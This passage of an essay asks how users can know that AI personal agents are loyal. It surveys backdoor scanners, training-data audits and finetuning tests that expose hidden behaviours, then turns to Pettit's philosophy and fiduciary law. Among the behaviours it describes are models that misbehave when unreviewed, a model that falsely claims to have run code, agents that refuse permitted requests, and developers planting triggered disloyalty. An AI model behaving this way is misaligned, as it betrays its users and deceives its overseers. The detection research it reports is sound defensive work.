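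CaMeL can also make an agent less capable, because the planner has to prepare for situations it can't see. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the version by Foerster and colleagues retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

### Scanning the weights

Spending caps and policies don't show whether anybody planted a loyalty in the model. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without knowing the trigger or the behavior in advance. It relies on three signs that Microsoft's researchers found in backdoored models.

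- The model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- When the researchers prompt it with special markers from its chat format, it tends to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- Partial or misspelled versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner collects the text the model has memorized, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. AuditBench did not settle whether a model would reveal a secret password, but Microsoft's results suggest that some would.

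If partial triggers work, a secret string may also be much easier to hit by chance than its length suggests. Suppose the first four characters of a 20-character password were enough. A random string of letters and digits would match them about once in 15 million tries. A million users running 1,000 random tests each would hit the trigger about 68 times in total, but would practically never hit it if all 20 characters were required.

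Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that customers reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor. The loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger studied had neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed response, so it would probably be hard for the scanner to detect.

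### Reading the training data

An investigator with access to the training data can search it for examples that teach disloyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried this with three training sets in which their planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the conversations. They drew 100 conversations from each set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The planted examples accounted for five of the seven conversations with the highest rating in the first set, three of five in the second, and one of three in the third.

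These counts are too small to estimate a rate reliably, but a single real example could be enough to start an investigation. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 planted conversations, so the monitor probably gave fewer than half of them its top rating.

Reading a small sample would probably miss a much smaller attack. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If those 250 were hidden among a million documents, a random sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. A monitor would have to read the whole collection, and it could still miss the attack, because Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks harmless.

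For a user who suspects the developer, a more basic problem is that the developer keeps the records. A disloyal developer could hand over a dataset without the examples that planted the loyalty. Data monitoring is better suited to an honest developer that wants to catch a disloyal employee or supplier.

### Can a little training expose a loyalty?

A model that already has a hidden tendency may need less training to show it openly than a model that has to learn it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a four-step test.

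1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior. They don't need to contain the trigger.
2. Train the model on them briefly, usually for 100 steps, changing only a random fraction p of its trainable parameters.
3. Measure how strongly the model now shows the behavior on new prompts, and divide by the result of training all of those parameters.
4. Repeat the test with a control, which can be a model believed not to have the behavior or a behavior that the suspect model is believed not to have.

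If the suspect model reaches a much higher score than the control when the same small fraction of parameters is trained in each, it probably had the tendency already. The fraction must be large enough for the model to learn something, but small enough that the control can't reach a similar score.

Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their responses. One model, for example, left out obvious safety warnings. The researchers tried ten prompting methods to provoke the behavior, and none distinguished these models from honest controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from the controls. When the researchers compared behaviors within each model instead of using an honest control, the training method identified the hidden behavior in four of the five.

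The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their original model, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviors. The researchers had selected models that showed their behaviors fairly clearly, so these may have been easier cases. A final test used a fault that nobody is known to have planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an extensive earlier search had not found in this model.

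This approach could make the search for a personal agent's loyalty much shorter. In the earlier example, an auditor had to test ten companies across 20 kinds of task, which made 200 combinations. If the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, ten sets of examples might be enough, one for each company the agent could favor. But nobody has shown that this works for commercial favoritism.

Kane and colleagues caution that they don't know how often their method misses a hidden behavior or wrongly reports one, and that they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor must already suspect a particular kind of behavior, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. The auditor also needs permission to train the model, which the developer of a commercial agent may refuse.

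### Why a clean inspection is not a guarantee

Suppose 1 in 1,000 developers plants a loyalty, and that all these inspections together catch 80% of planted loyalties while wrongly flagging 5% of honest models. A clean result lowers the chance that an agent has a planted loyalty from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700, which is useful evidence for a user choosing between agents. If the inspections flag the agent, the chance rises to only about 1.6%, so the user would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

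Researchers would have to estimate the 80% by planting loyalties and then looking for them. A developer who has read the same research can choose a kind of loyalty that the inspections tend to miss. If the inspections flag that kind no more often than they flag honest models, a clean result leaves the chance of a hidden loyalty at 1 in 1,000. The card's $500 monthly limit holds whichever loyalty the developer chose.

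## Does loyalty mean good conduct, or readiness to act well in other circumstances?

The $500 limit on the prepaid card protects the user whether or not the agent is loyal. A user who wants the agent to be loyal as well as harmless has to decide what loyalty means. If it means good conduct, an agent that serves its user on all 36,500 tasks is loyal. But loyalty may also depend on how the agent would have acted in other circumstances, in which case even a perfect record on all of those tasks doesn't settle whether the agent is loyal.

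Common accounts of loyalty between people include more than conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes it mainly as perseverance in an association to which a person is committed, with close friendship as the model. In *Loyalty and Virtues*, R. E. Ewin quotes John Ladd's view that loyalty includes carrying out one's duties to someone, but also implies an attitude towards them. Both perseverance and attitude are hard to infer from a record of conduct. Perseverance shows only when staying has disadvantages, which may never happen in five years of booking hotels.

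### A friend who would leave if it paid

The philosopher Philip Pettit worked out a detailed theory of this in his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*. His central examples are love, friendship, honesty and respect.

Suppose a friend drives you to hospital appointments, lends you money and takes your side in arguments for twenty years. After he dies, you learn that he did it because he hoped to inherit your house, and that he would have dropped you as soon as a richer friend came along. None did, so he gave you every lift that a real friend would have given. On Pettit's account, he gave you help, which Pettit calls a thin benefit, but not friendship.

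1. In the circumstances that actually occurred, the opportunist and a real friend would have done the same things.
2. A real friend would have given you something valuable that the opportunist did not.
3. That valuable thing therefore can't consist only of what someone does in the circumstances that occur.
4. What the opportunist lacked was a disposition to help you because you were his friend, which would have led him to help even when it didn't pay.

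The argument depends mostly on the second step. Most people would feel that they had lost something on discovering that this friend was an opportunist, even though he is dead and can't desert anyone. That counts against the objection that we dislike discovering an opportunist only because he is likely to desert us later.

Honesty works the same way. Paul Hurley's review of *The Robust Demands of the Good* explains this using Pettit's distinction between acts and actions. Suppose two sellers tell you the truth about a used car, one out of honesty and the other because a lie wouldn't help him sell it. Both perform the same right act, but their actions differ because an action, in Pettit's sense, includes the disposition behind it. The second seller is disposed to deceive you whenever a lie would benefit him.

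The University of Oxford's *Making Good 1*, the abstract of a lecture by Pettit, describes a loyal person as one who shows concern for your interests in a range of possible scenarios, "not just in actual or probable circumstances".

The value of friendship depends on a disposition your friend has now, which explains both what he does and what he would do in other circumstances. If the same is true of an AI agent, whatever makes it loyal or disloyal is already present in the model before any trigger arrives.

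### Which circumstances count?

Nobody is a friend in every imaginable situation, and Pettit doesn't require it. He restricts the range in three ways.

- Something must call for the benefit. An honest person tells you the truth when you need information, but doesn't have to recite truths all day.
- No weightier reason may stand against it. In *A Morality Fit for Humans* (Pettit, 2023), he recalls an old joke about a friend who readily helps you move apartment but hesitates when you ask for help moving a body.
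- The person must still have the disposition and be able to act on it. If your friend is unconscious when you need him, or if the friendship ends ten years from now, that doesn't make him a false friend today.

Within this range, how likely a circumstance is makes no difference. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen falls for Jack, who calls himself Ernest in London. Pettit doubts that she loves him, since her attachment may depend only on his being called Ernest. Few people discover that their beloved has a different name, but that doesn't make her attachment any less dependent on the name.

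Pettit wrote about people, but his three restrictions also sort the situations a personal agent might face.

| Situation | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a mortgage | Yes | It is an ordinary occasion to serve the user, even if it never comes |
| The developer's partner has empty hotel rooms to fill | Yes | The developer's profit doesn't outweigh the user's interest |
| The user wants help forging a payslip | No | There are weightier reasons to refuse |
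| A thief sends exactly the email that the landlord would have sent | Probably not | The agent can't tell the difference, which is a good excuse |
| A huge mailbox pushes the user's instruction out of the agent's memory | Probably not | The agent no longer has what it needs to obey |
| A string of 100,000 random characters makes the agent malfunction | Probably not | The string disables the agent, much as a drug might disable a person |
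| An email contains the developer's secret password | Disputed | It depends on whether the password destroys a loyal disposition or reveals a disloyal one |

On Pettit's theory, therefore, loyalty requires more than a good average but less than good behavior on every input. An agent that misbehaves once in a million tasks is not loyal if that task is a mortgage and it misbehaves to enrich its developer, but an agent that fails on a meaningless string may still be loyal. Pettit's range is one possible choice of the set S in the formal claims, but deciding what belongs in it takes moral judgment.

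### Gold diggers and passwords

One of the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson's two objections to Pettit's account of love is that caring for someone throughout the range of situations Pettit specifies is not sufficient for love. Suppose a gold digger looks after a rich partner attentively, but would stop if the money ran out. Pettit excludes situations in which the disposition to care has disappeared. If losing the money would destroy the gold digger's disposition, the situation in which the partner is poor doesn't count, and the care given so far qualifies as love on Pettit's account.

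Ferguson draws an even stranger result from Pettit's test, which can count the more fickle of two lovers as the one who loves. If a bad haircut would only block a lover's disposition to care, that lover fails the test. A lover whose disposition would be destroyed by the haircut can pass.

A backdoor raises the same problem. Suppose an agent serves its user faithfully until an email arrives containing the developer's password, and then empties the user's account. If the password destroyed a loyal disposition, the theft falls outside the range of circumstances that count, and the agent was loyal until that moment. A definition that allows this doesn't help anyone worried about a disloyal developer.

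Pettit answers that a gold digger is still disposed to sponge off the partner after the money has gone, since losing the chance to exercise a disposition doesn't remove it. Likewise, one can say that the agent was disposed all along to serve the user only until its developer wanted something else.

This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to Ferguson, because we now have to ask *why* the agent serves its user, not only in how many situations it does so. The password and the random string can both lead to disaster after years of good service, but someone trained the agent to respond to the password for their own benefit, whereas the random string works because of a flaw in the model.

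Ferguson's other objection is that love doesn't require care throughout the range. You can love someone without having had occasion to do anything for them. A single kind act can be an act of love if you do it for the right reasons, even if you wouldn't have done it in some other situation. On his account, being in love means being disposed to perform acts of love in a suitable proportion of the possible situations that call for them, and how large that proportion must be depends on the context.

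Ferguson's "suitable proportion" is a proportion of possible situations, whereas the average-usage claim concerns the tasks a particular user happens to have. His threshold suits love better than it suits agents. People forgive a lover who occasionally fails them, but an agent that betrays its user only on mortgages might also meet the threshold, even though most of the user's money is at stake in that one task.

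### Why care about improbable situations?

Pettit admits that his theory leaves a puzzle about why people, who normally discount unlikely dangers, shouldn't also discount the unlikely situations in which a friend would desert them.

Pettit's answer depends on what decides whether the danger occurs. With natural hazards such as viruses, it is reasonable to care about probability, and we get vaccinated to make illness less likely. When another person's choice decides the matter, he thinks we also want security, meaning that we don't want to be at the mercy of their moods and incentives. A true friend provides some of this security because he doesn't work out each time whether helping us is worth his while.

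A personal agent's honest mistakes resemble the virus, so a user can reasonably care about how often they occur. A planted loyalty depends on what a developer chooses, so on Pettit's view its rarity doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. This is a moral argument for worst-case guarantees, in addition to the practical one that a developer can hide bad behavior from tests.

In *The Value of Robustness* (2018), Ferguson doubts that a friend's disposition makes you less vulnerable to him. If he can stop being your friend whenever he likes, you still depend on his will. Love often makes people more vulnerable overall, and they want it anyway. Ferguson concludes that we value robustness simply because it makes us more likely to receive the benefit.

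Pettit replies that he meant to explain why people, once they depend on someone, care about that person's conduct even in improbable situations, not why they want love or friendship. He adds that a disposition can provide extra security without lasting forever or removing every danger. This reply works reasonably well for friends, who seldom change overnight, but less well for an agent whose developer can replace the model in the next update.

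Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson criticized Pettit's earlier theory of political freedom in 2007, arguing that possible wrongs should matter in proportion to their probability. On this approach, a user should spend at most about $50 to prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000 to a hidden trigger, and practically nothing if the chance is one in a billion.

A defender of Pettit can answer that the developer controls this probability. If the developer runs short of money, the chance of theft might go from one in a billion to near certainty in an afternoon, without the user noticing. But a careful user can include the probability of the developer running short of money in the estimate. Goodin and Jackson's approach seems the better guide to precautions, since a household also has to worry about its bank, its locksmith and its cleaner, and can't guard against everything they might do. It's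 a worse guide to what loyalty is, because it would be odd to call a friend loyal if he would betray you for a large enough sum, even if you're safe because nobody will ever offer it.

In *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019), Vuko Andrić argues that Pettit's form of consequentialism implies very implausible judgments about value. On this theory, the right choice is the one with the best consequences, and those consequences include robust goods such as friendship.

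Suppose a loyal agent makes honest mistakes that cost its user some money, while a disloyal one makes no mistakes and would betray its user only in a situation that never arises. If loyalty has value of its own, some loss must be worth accepting for it. Losing $5 to have the loyal agent seems sensible and losing $50,000 seems absurd, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the limit.

Pettit accepts that different values may lack exact weights, so that some options can't be ranked against each other. That is plausible, though it won't help a user who has to choose between two products. One can still agree that loyalty goes beyond actual conduct without being able to put a dollar value on it.

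### Relying on an agent and trusting it

Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbors could tell the time by them. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Baier observed that we can also rely on people we don't trust, as when we count on shoppers to behave because they fear the security guards. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which is why they can betray you.

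After 109,500 clean average-usage tests, a user can rely on an agent in about the way Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits, which is enough for ordering lunch. The tests provide much weaker grounds for trust, because a developer with bad intentions can build an agent that behaves just as regularly.

It's doubtful whether an agent could have goodwill. Hurley imagines a stranger who is conditioned, like the criminal in *A Clockwork Orange*, and then does him favors even more reliably than his friends do. Hurley might value the favors but wouldn't think he had gained a friend. This is an objection to Pettit because the stranger provides the benefit robustly, yet something still seems to be missing.

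A trained agent resembles Hurley's stranger, because its developer trained it to be helpful just as the stranger was conditioned to be. But someone who buys a personal agent is not usually looking for a friend, and would be glad to have those reliable favors. Hurley's objection is therefore serious for a theory of friendship but much less so for a standard that agents have to meet. If anyone's goodwill matters here, it is that of the agent's developers, who can make promises to the user and break them.

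### Two agents with the same record

Suppose Alice and Ben lead identical lives and each use an agent for five years. Alice's agent is honest. The developer of Ben's agent has trained it to steer any mortgage above $500,000 to a partner lender at a worse rate. Alice and Ben both rent throughout, so neither asks about a mortgage. The agents produce the same output on all 36,500 tasks, and Alice and Ben end up with the same savings and have stayed in the same hotels.

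The average-usage side is right that a trigger Ben never encountered cost him no money. But people can wrong each other without causing a loss. If a shop knowingly sells you a smoke alarm with no sensor, it has wronged you even if your house never catches fire, because you didn't get the protection you paid for.

Ben's case is similar. A request for a mortgage is well within Pettit's range because it is an ordinary occasion to serve the user, the agent has no good reason to favor the lender, and it is able to compare interest rates. So Ben thought his agent was loyal, but its loyalty depended on his not buying an expensive house.

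In the smoke alarm case, only the shop wronged anybody. Likewise, unless agents turn out to have attitudes and responsibilities of their own, only the developer wronged Ben. It did so before the agent's first task, by misleading him about what he was getting and secretly taking control of a decision he thought was his. We can still call the agent disloyal to describe how it would act, without blaming it.

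If the agent's preference for the lender had arisen by accident, as DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write insecure code when prompts mention Tibet may have, Ben would have the same agent with the same record. He would own a defective product, but nobody would have betrayed him unless the developer had discovered the preference and kept quiet about it.

Clara, a third user, has the same life as Alice and Ben. Her agent considers on every task, rather than only at a fixed trigger, whether favoring the developer would be profitable and safe, and for five years it always concludes that it wouldn't be. In an ordinary hotel booking, Ben's agent may weigh price, location and taste exactly as Alice's does. On Ferguson's account, one could then call each of those bookings a loyal act, although the agent as a whole isn't loyal. Clara's agent books the right hotel only because cheating isn't worth the risk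 that day. Clara is in the same position as the person with the twenty-year friend, and her agent seems the most disloyal of the three, although all three have the same record.

An agent that would betray any user who became rich isn't loyal to Ben, because Ben could become rich. A developer might instead make the agent betray only one person, such as a particular judge. It's harder to say that this agent is disloyal to Ben, since no change in his circumstances would make him that judge. Ben could still complain if the developer had told all its users that the agent favored nobody.

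Even Alice is less secure than her agent's loyalty suggests. Pettit often discusses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, and imagines Torvald as a husband who lets his wife Nora do as she pleases, although the law would allow him to stop her. Pettit thinks Nora isn't free, because she acts only with Torvald's permission. Alice's developer is in a similar position to Torvald, since it could send her a disloyal model tomorrow. Pettit's remedy for such unequal power is a law that restrains the stronger party, however kind that party is.

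## What standard does the law of loyalty set?

The law already restrains trustees, lawyers and many others who have power over the people whose affairs they manage. A fiduciary is someone who has discretion over another person's interests and is supposed to use it for that person's benefit. Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which concerns how well they do the work, and a duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests they serve. Courts judge a single lapse very differently under the two duties.

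### Sixty bookings by a human agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of American law on agents, meaning people and companies that act for others. An agent must work with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. The agent must also act loyally for the client's benefit, and may not use the position to obtain a material benefit from an outsider unless the client knows the facts and consents.

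Suppose a human travel agent books 60 hotels for a client. On six bookings, the agent misses a cheaper room because a website was slow to update. Competent agents do this now and then, so it may not be a breach of care. On one other booking, the hotel secretly pays the agent $50. That is a breach of loyalty even if the hotel is the best in town and the client has no complaint about the other 59 bookings.

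The English case *Boston Deep Sea Fishing and Ice Co v Ansell* (1888) shows that a good record helps little. A fishing company's managing director had taken a secret commission from a shipbuilder. The Court of Appeal held that this justified his dismissal, although the company learned of it only after dismissing him.

| | Care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| What a court examines | How the work compares with that of other competent agents | Whether the agent had an undisclosed interest of their own |
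| Good faith | Helps the agent | Doesn't excuse an undisclosed conflict |
| 59 good bookings out of 60 | Some evidence of competence | No defense for the other one |
| Loss to the client | Necessary for damages | Not necessary |
| What the agent pays | The client's loss | The agent's profit, and sometimes the fee as well |

An average-usage claim fits the duty of care well. If competent agents make a mistake on 1 booking in 100, an error rate of 1 in 200 is a good defense against a charge of carelessness, but not against a charge of taking a bribe.

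But legal loyalty also demands much less than good behavior on every input. An agent that pays a thief who perfectly imitates the landlord has served the thief's interest, yet a court would treat this as a matter of care rather than loyalty because the agent gained nothing. The court would ask whether a competent agent would have checked the new bank details.

### The lease of Romford Market

The classic case on loyalty is *Keech v Sandford*, which Lord Chancellor King decided in 1726. A trustee held the lease of Romford Market for a child. When the lease was about to run out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he would have had trouble enforcing the terms against a child. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

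The child seems to have lost nothing, because the landlord would not have renewed the lease for him. King still ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and the profits. He found no fraud, and he admitted that the rule might seem hard, since it made the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, few beneficiaries would get renewals.

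A trustee who wants the lease for himself may ask for the renewal half-heartedly, or hint to the landlord that a refusal would be welcome. The court sees the same refusal it would see if he had asked in earnest. A judge who had to tell honest trustees from dishonest ones would often get it wrong, and trustees would know that. Under King's rule the judge doesn't have to tell them apart, because neither kind can keep the lease.

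American trust law developed the same idea into the "no further inquiry" rule. If a trustee sells trust property to himself, the beneficiary can undo the sale, and the court won't hear evidence that the price was fair. The trustee can avoid this by getting permission beforehand from a court or from beneficiaries who know all the facts. The person who sets up a trust can also authorize such deals in advance.

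### Should a court hear that the deal was fair?

John Langbein, a law professor at Yale, thought the rule was too strict. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), he argued that a trustee who made a conflicted deal should be able to defend it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. A conflict doesn't always do harm, and the strict rule discourages deals from which both sides would gain. He also thought the rule had outlived its original justification. Courts in Keech's time were poor at establishing facts, but modern courts can question witnesses and demand documents, and modern trustees keep better records. Lawmakers had already exempted many common conflicts, such as a bank depositing trust money with itself. Company law also often lets directors defend a conflicted deal as fair.

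Melanie Leslie replied the same year with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*. Shareholders can sell their shares if they distrust the directors, but a beneficiary usually can't leave a trust, and may be a child or know very little about it. The trustee also controls most of the evidence. If courts had to decide whether each deal was fair, suing would cost more and succeed less often, so trustees would have less to fear. The strict rule also prevents fewer good deals than it appears to, because a trustee can disclose a good deal and ask for permission.

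Both arguments apply to a personal agent. Suppose the partner's hotel is the best choice for 18 of the user's 60 bookings. A ban on booking it would make those 18 bookings worse to prevent six overcharges, which is Langbein's point. But if the developer may defend each booking as fair, the user has to argue about hotel quality with a company that holds all the records and understands the model far better, and nobody would do that over $40.

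Leslie's argument seems stronger to me, mainly because a model's reasons are much harder to examine than a trustee's. Langbein's improved courts can demand the developer's emails, but they can't question a model's weights as they would a witness. Users can also keep most of the good deals if the developer has to credit every commission to their accounts. The developer then gains nothing from the commission by steering a user to the partner, and the partner's hotel remains available on the 18 occasions when it is best. This doesn't work when the developer sells its own goods, because its profit is then part of the price.

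### When nobody discovers the breach

The law of loyalty removes conflicts of interest where it can, requires trustees to disclose the rest, and afterwards takes away any profit made from a conflict. These rules do not guarantee in advance that a trustee will be honest, because a trustee with no conflicts and no history of misconduct can still steal the trust's money.

The strict no-conflict rule makes breaches easier to prove. The user only needs evidence of a secret commission, whereas a fairness test requires showing that a booking was worse than some alternative. A commission usually involves a contract, a payment and several people who know about it, so one document could expose an arrangement that would take a user about 18,000 random tests to catch. The rule helps much less if the developer favors its own products or a politician, because there may be no payment from an outsider to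 find.

If nobody finds the evidence, the breach is still a breach, but nothing happens to the developer. Let g be the developer's gain from a disloyal act and q the chance that somebody discovers it. If the only consequence of discovery is that the developer hands over the gain, its expected profit is

$$(1-q)\,g,$$

which is above zero unless discovery is certain. To make the act unprofitable on average, the total payment P has to satisfy

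$$P \ge \frac{g}{q}.$$

For a $50 commission, the payment P has to be at least $500 if the chance of discovery, q, is 1 in 10, and at least $50,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. American courts can add to the repayment by denying a disloyal agent its fee and, in bad cases, by awarding punitive damages. But no payment is large enough if q is zero, and a developer that hides its disloyalty behind a secret trigger is trying to make q as small as possible.

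The law also does not go as far as Pettit's theory, on which loyalty depends on what someone would do in other circumstances. A trustee who would accept a bribe but is never offered one has broken no duty. Ben's agent would have steered him to a partner lender if he had ever asked for a large mortgage. If his developer were a fiduciary, Ben would have a stronger case than the trustee's beneficiary, because he could argue that the developer had to disclose its arrangement with the lender whether or not he wanted a mortgage.

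### Making developers fiduciaries

Ben's developer probably isn't a fiduciary. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026, explain why existing law is unlikely to make it one. Courts treat software as a tool of the person who uses it, so the program can't owe anybody a duty, and it has no money to pay damages. The company isn't an agent in the legal sense either, because an agent's client must directly control what the agent does. They therefore want Congress to impose a statutory duty of loyalty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers it to users.

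The duty of loyalty would apply only while an agent is acting for a user, and only within the task the user delegated. It would start in fields such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. Companies would have at least four obligations.

- Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- Prevent the agent from steering users to the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
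- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The obligation on data is as strict as the rule in *Keech*. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty if they trade shares on a client's information, even if the client loses nothing. The obligation on steering is looser, because a company would breach it only by materially undermining the user's interests. To establish a breach, someone would have to compare hotels again, which the strict rule avoids.

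They don't think disclosure alone is enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Users of agents may also never see the options the agent rejected. They don't expect private lawsuits to be enough either, since the typical breach is invisible to users and costs each one very little. They propose that companies report incidents such as unauthorized actions and financial losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. The FTC cases against AI companies that they cite concern exaggerated claims, such as DoNotPay's about its "AI lawyer", rather than conflicts of interest. Incident reports, like users' own complaints, would help only with breaches that someone has noticed.

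### The AI AGENT Act

A bill with similar aims is already before the US Senate. It began in June 2026 as a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Warner formally introduced it on July 21, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It doesn't look likely to pass soon, since Warner said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* in September that he thought a set of safety protocols was the only AI legislation Congress could achieve in the short term.

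The bill would give people the right to have an agent of their choice act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American users. In return, agents would owe their users duties that resemble a fiduciary's. Under the June draft, an agent must not manage a user's affairs in any way that

- "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user",
- will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or
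- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

The draft has a separate duty of care, based on what an ordinarily prudent person would do, and a duty to keep real-time records that the user can see. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill lists the same main duties.

The first of the three clauses is weaker than the rule in *Keech*, because it applies only if the user suffers a detriment. An agent that takes a secret $50 for booking the best hotel in town doesn't obviously violate it, although the user might reasonably have expected no secret payments. The wording is also odd, because the draft defines a custodial user agent as software, which doesn't collect commissions. Presumably the FTC would interpret the clause to cover the company that collects them, and the other two clauses would prohibit most steering anyway.

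The draft is stricter about consent than traditional law, which lets a human travel agent keep a commission if they disclose it and the client agrees. Under the draft, neither terms of service nor "any form of user consent" can waive the duties.

The company's own obligation looks more like care than loyalty. It must take "reasonable measures" to ensure that its agents comply, and it is responsible for their violations if they form a "pattern or practice". One disloyal act in 36,500 tasks may not be a pattern. However, another clause requires the FTC to set up a procedure for removing a company from its register if the company's agent "has violated" the duties. That clause doesn't mention a pattern, so it is somewhat unclear whether a single violation is enough. Deliberate disloyalty should be an easier case, though the FTC would still have to discover it. A company that trained its agent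 to steer users' choice of mortgage has plainly not taken reasonable measures to prevent disloyalty, and one could argue that it was in breach before any user asked for a mortgage.

The draft also does not cover some of the companies that could plant a loyalty. Its duties fall on whoever "operates or offers" an agent, expressly including people who run one for themselves. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would therefore count as the provider of their own agent and would have to register with the FTC before using it on a large platform. The company that trained the agent's underlying model would have no duties to them under these provisions, unless it also operated or offered an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal would cover that company.

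Penalties under the draft could be large, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. Federal law already allows civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of an FTC rule. If a developer gains $365 from each user through small overcharges, a penalty of that size would make cheating unprofitable as long as the chance of discovery was above about 0.7%. A court probably wouldn't impose $50 billion for a million users, but a smaller penalty could still deter the developer. The deterrent is weaker for mortgages. If steering one mortgage is worth $17,500 to the developer, the chance of discovery has to exceed 35% for the penalty to deter it, and a rare act is also harder to discover.

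Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet check whether agents comply, writing in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) that verifying an agent's faithfulness "poses a very hard technical problem". The records might show which hotel the agent booked, but current models' explanations of their choices aren't reliable. An agent also has to guess what its user wants, and a plausible wrong guess may look just like favoritism.

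Other parts of the bill address companies' motives instead. The bill forbids agents to use people's data for advertising or profiling, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects this to push companies toward subscriptions and flat fees. A company that earns the same fee whichever hotel its agent books has less reason to favor one. This is another use of the no-conflict rule, which people can apply without understanding the model. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss from an honest error, such as when an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" picks one far above the user's budget.

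### What would a certificate of loyalty rest on?

The FTC could recognize independent bodies to certify agents instead of checking every agent itself. Under the draft, a certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would treat the agent as compliant unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could not recognize a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent company. A certifier with ten equal customers would qualify, even though all its income came from companies it judged.

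*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, describes a test that a certifier might use. It starts from the fact that companies rarely promise loyalty. None of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok surveyed in April 2026 accepted a duty of loyalty. Consumer Reports has called for loyalty by design, but even its user agreement disclaims any fiduciary relationship.

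Greenwood wants companies to accept specific duties by contract instead of waiting for courts or Congress. Firms that sell software to lawyers often already agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because their customers might otherwise lose the privilege that protects their communications with clients. A contract is easier to get than a statute, though it may protect the user less. Courts usually limit damages for breach of contract to the customer's loss, so a user who proves a $5 overcharge may recover only $5, while a fiduciary has to give up its profit from the breach.

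The evaluation tests whether an agent keeps promises of this kind. It has 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. Greenwood ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions that set out its duties and limits, such as a maximum of $200 per purchase. Another language model judged whether each response met the expected standard. GPT-4o mini passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios (82.5%).

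In all seven failures, the model refused something it should have done. For example, when asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, it replied that this was outside its authorization. Such refusals are annoying, but they don't betray the user. The 82.5% score therefore mostly measures competence, and an agent that served its user perfectly except on mortgages above $500,000 could still score 100%.

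A separate score covers conflicts of interest. The model passed the only two consumer scenarios to which this score applied. In one, the user wanted the best 65-inch television for under $1,500. The model was supposed to disclose any affiliated sellers, and Greenwood acknowledges that its answer didn't do so explicitly. An earlier version of the software had also awarded passes where it found no conflict to test. For example, it passed a response about project management tools because it had detected no compensation. Greenwood corrected this, and the other 38 consumer scenarios now count as not applicable.

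Passing both cases is weak evidence of loyalty, because an agent that acted disloyally in 77% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of passing both. That calculation also assumes that the two cases are a random sample of the conflicts a user would meet, but Greenwood states that the scenarios are "curated rather than drawn from a natural distribution". The pass rates therefore don't support an average-usage claim about any particular user, and they don't support a worst-case claim either, since they cover only 47 inputs. They do show that this model, when told its duties, mostly kept to them in these cases. A company could use the same scenarios to check whether a new version of its agent does worse.

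Hand-picking the scenarios is reasonable, because a random sample of one person's tasks would contain few conflicts of interest. But as with the simulated mortgages, it would take about 300 cases without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%. Greenwood recommends expanding the collection to about 500 scenarios covering obligations in fields such as healthcare and finance.

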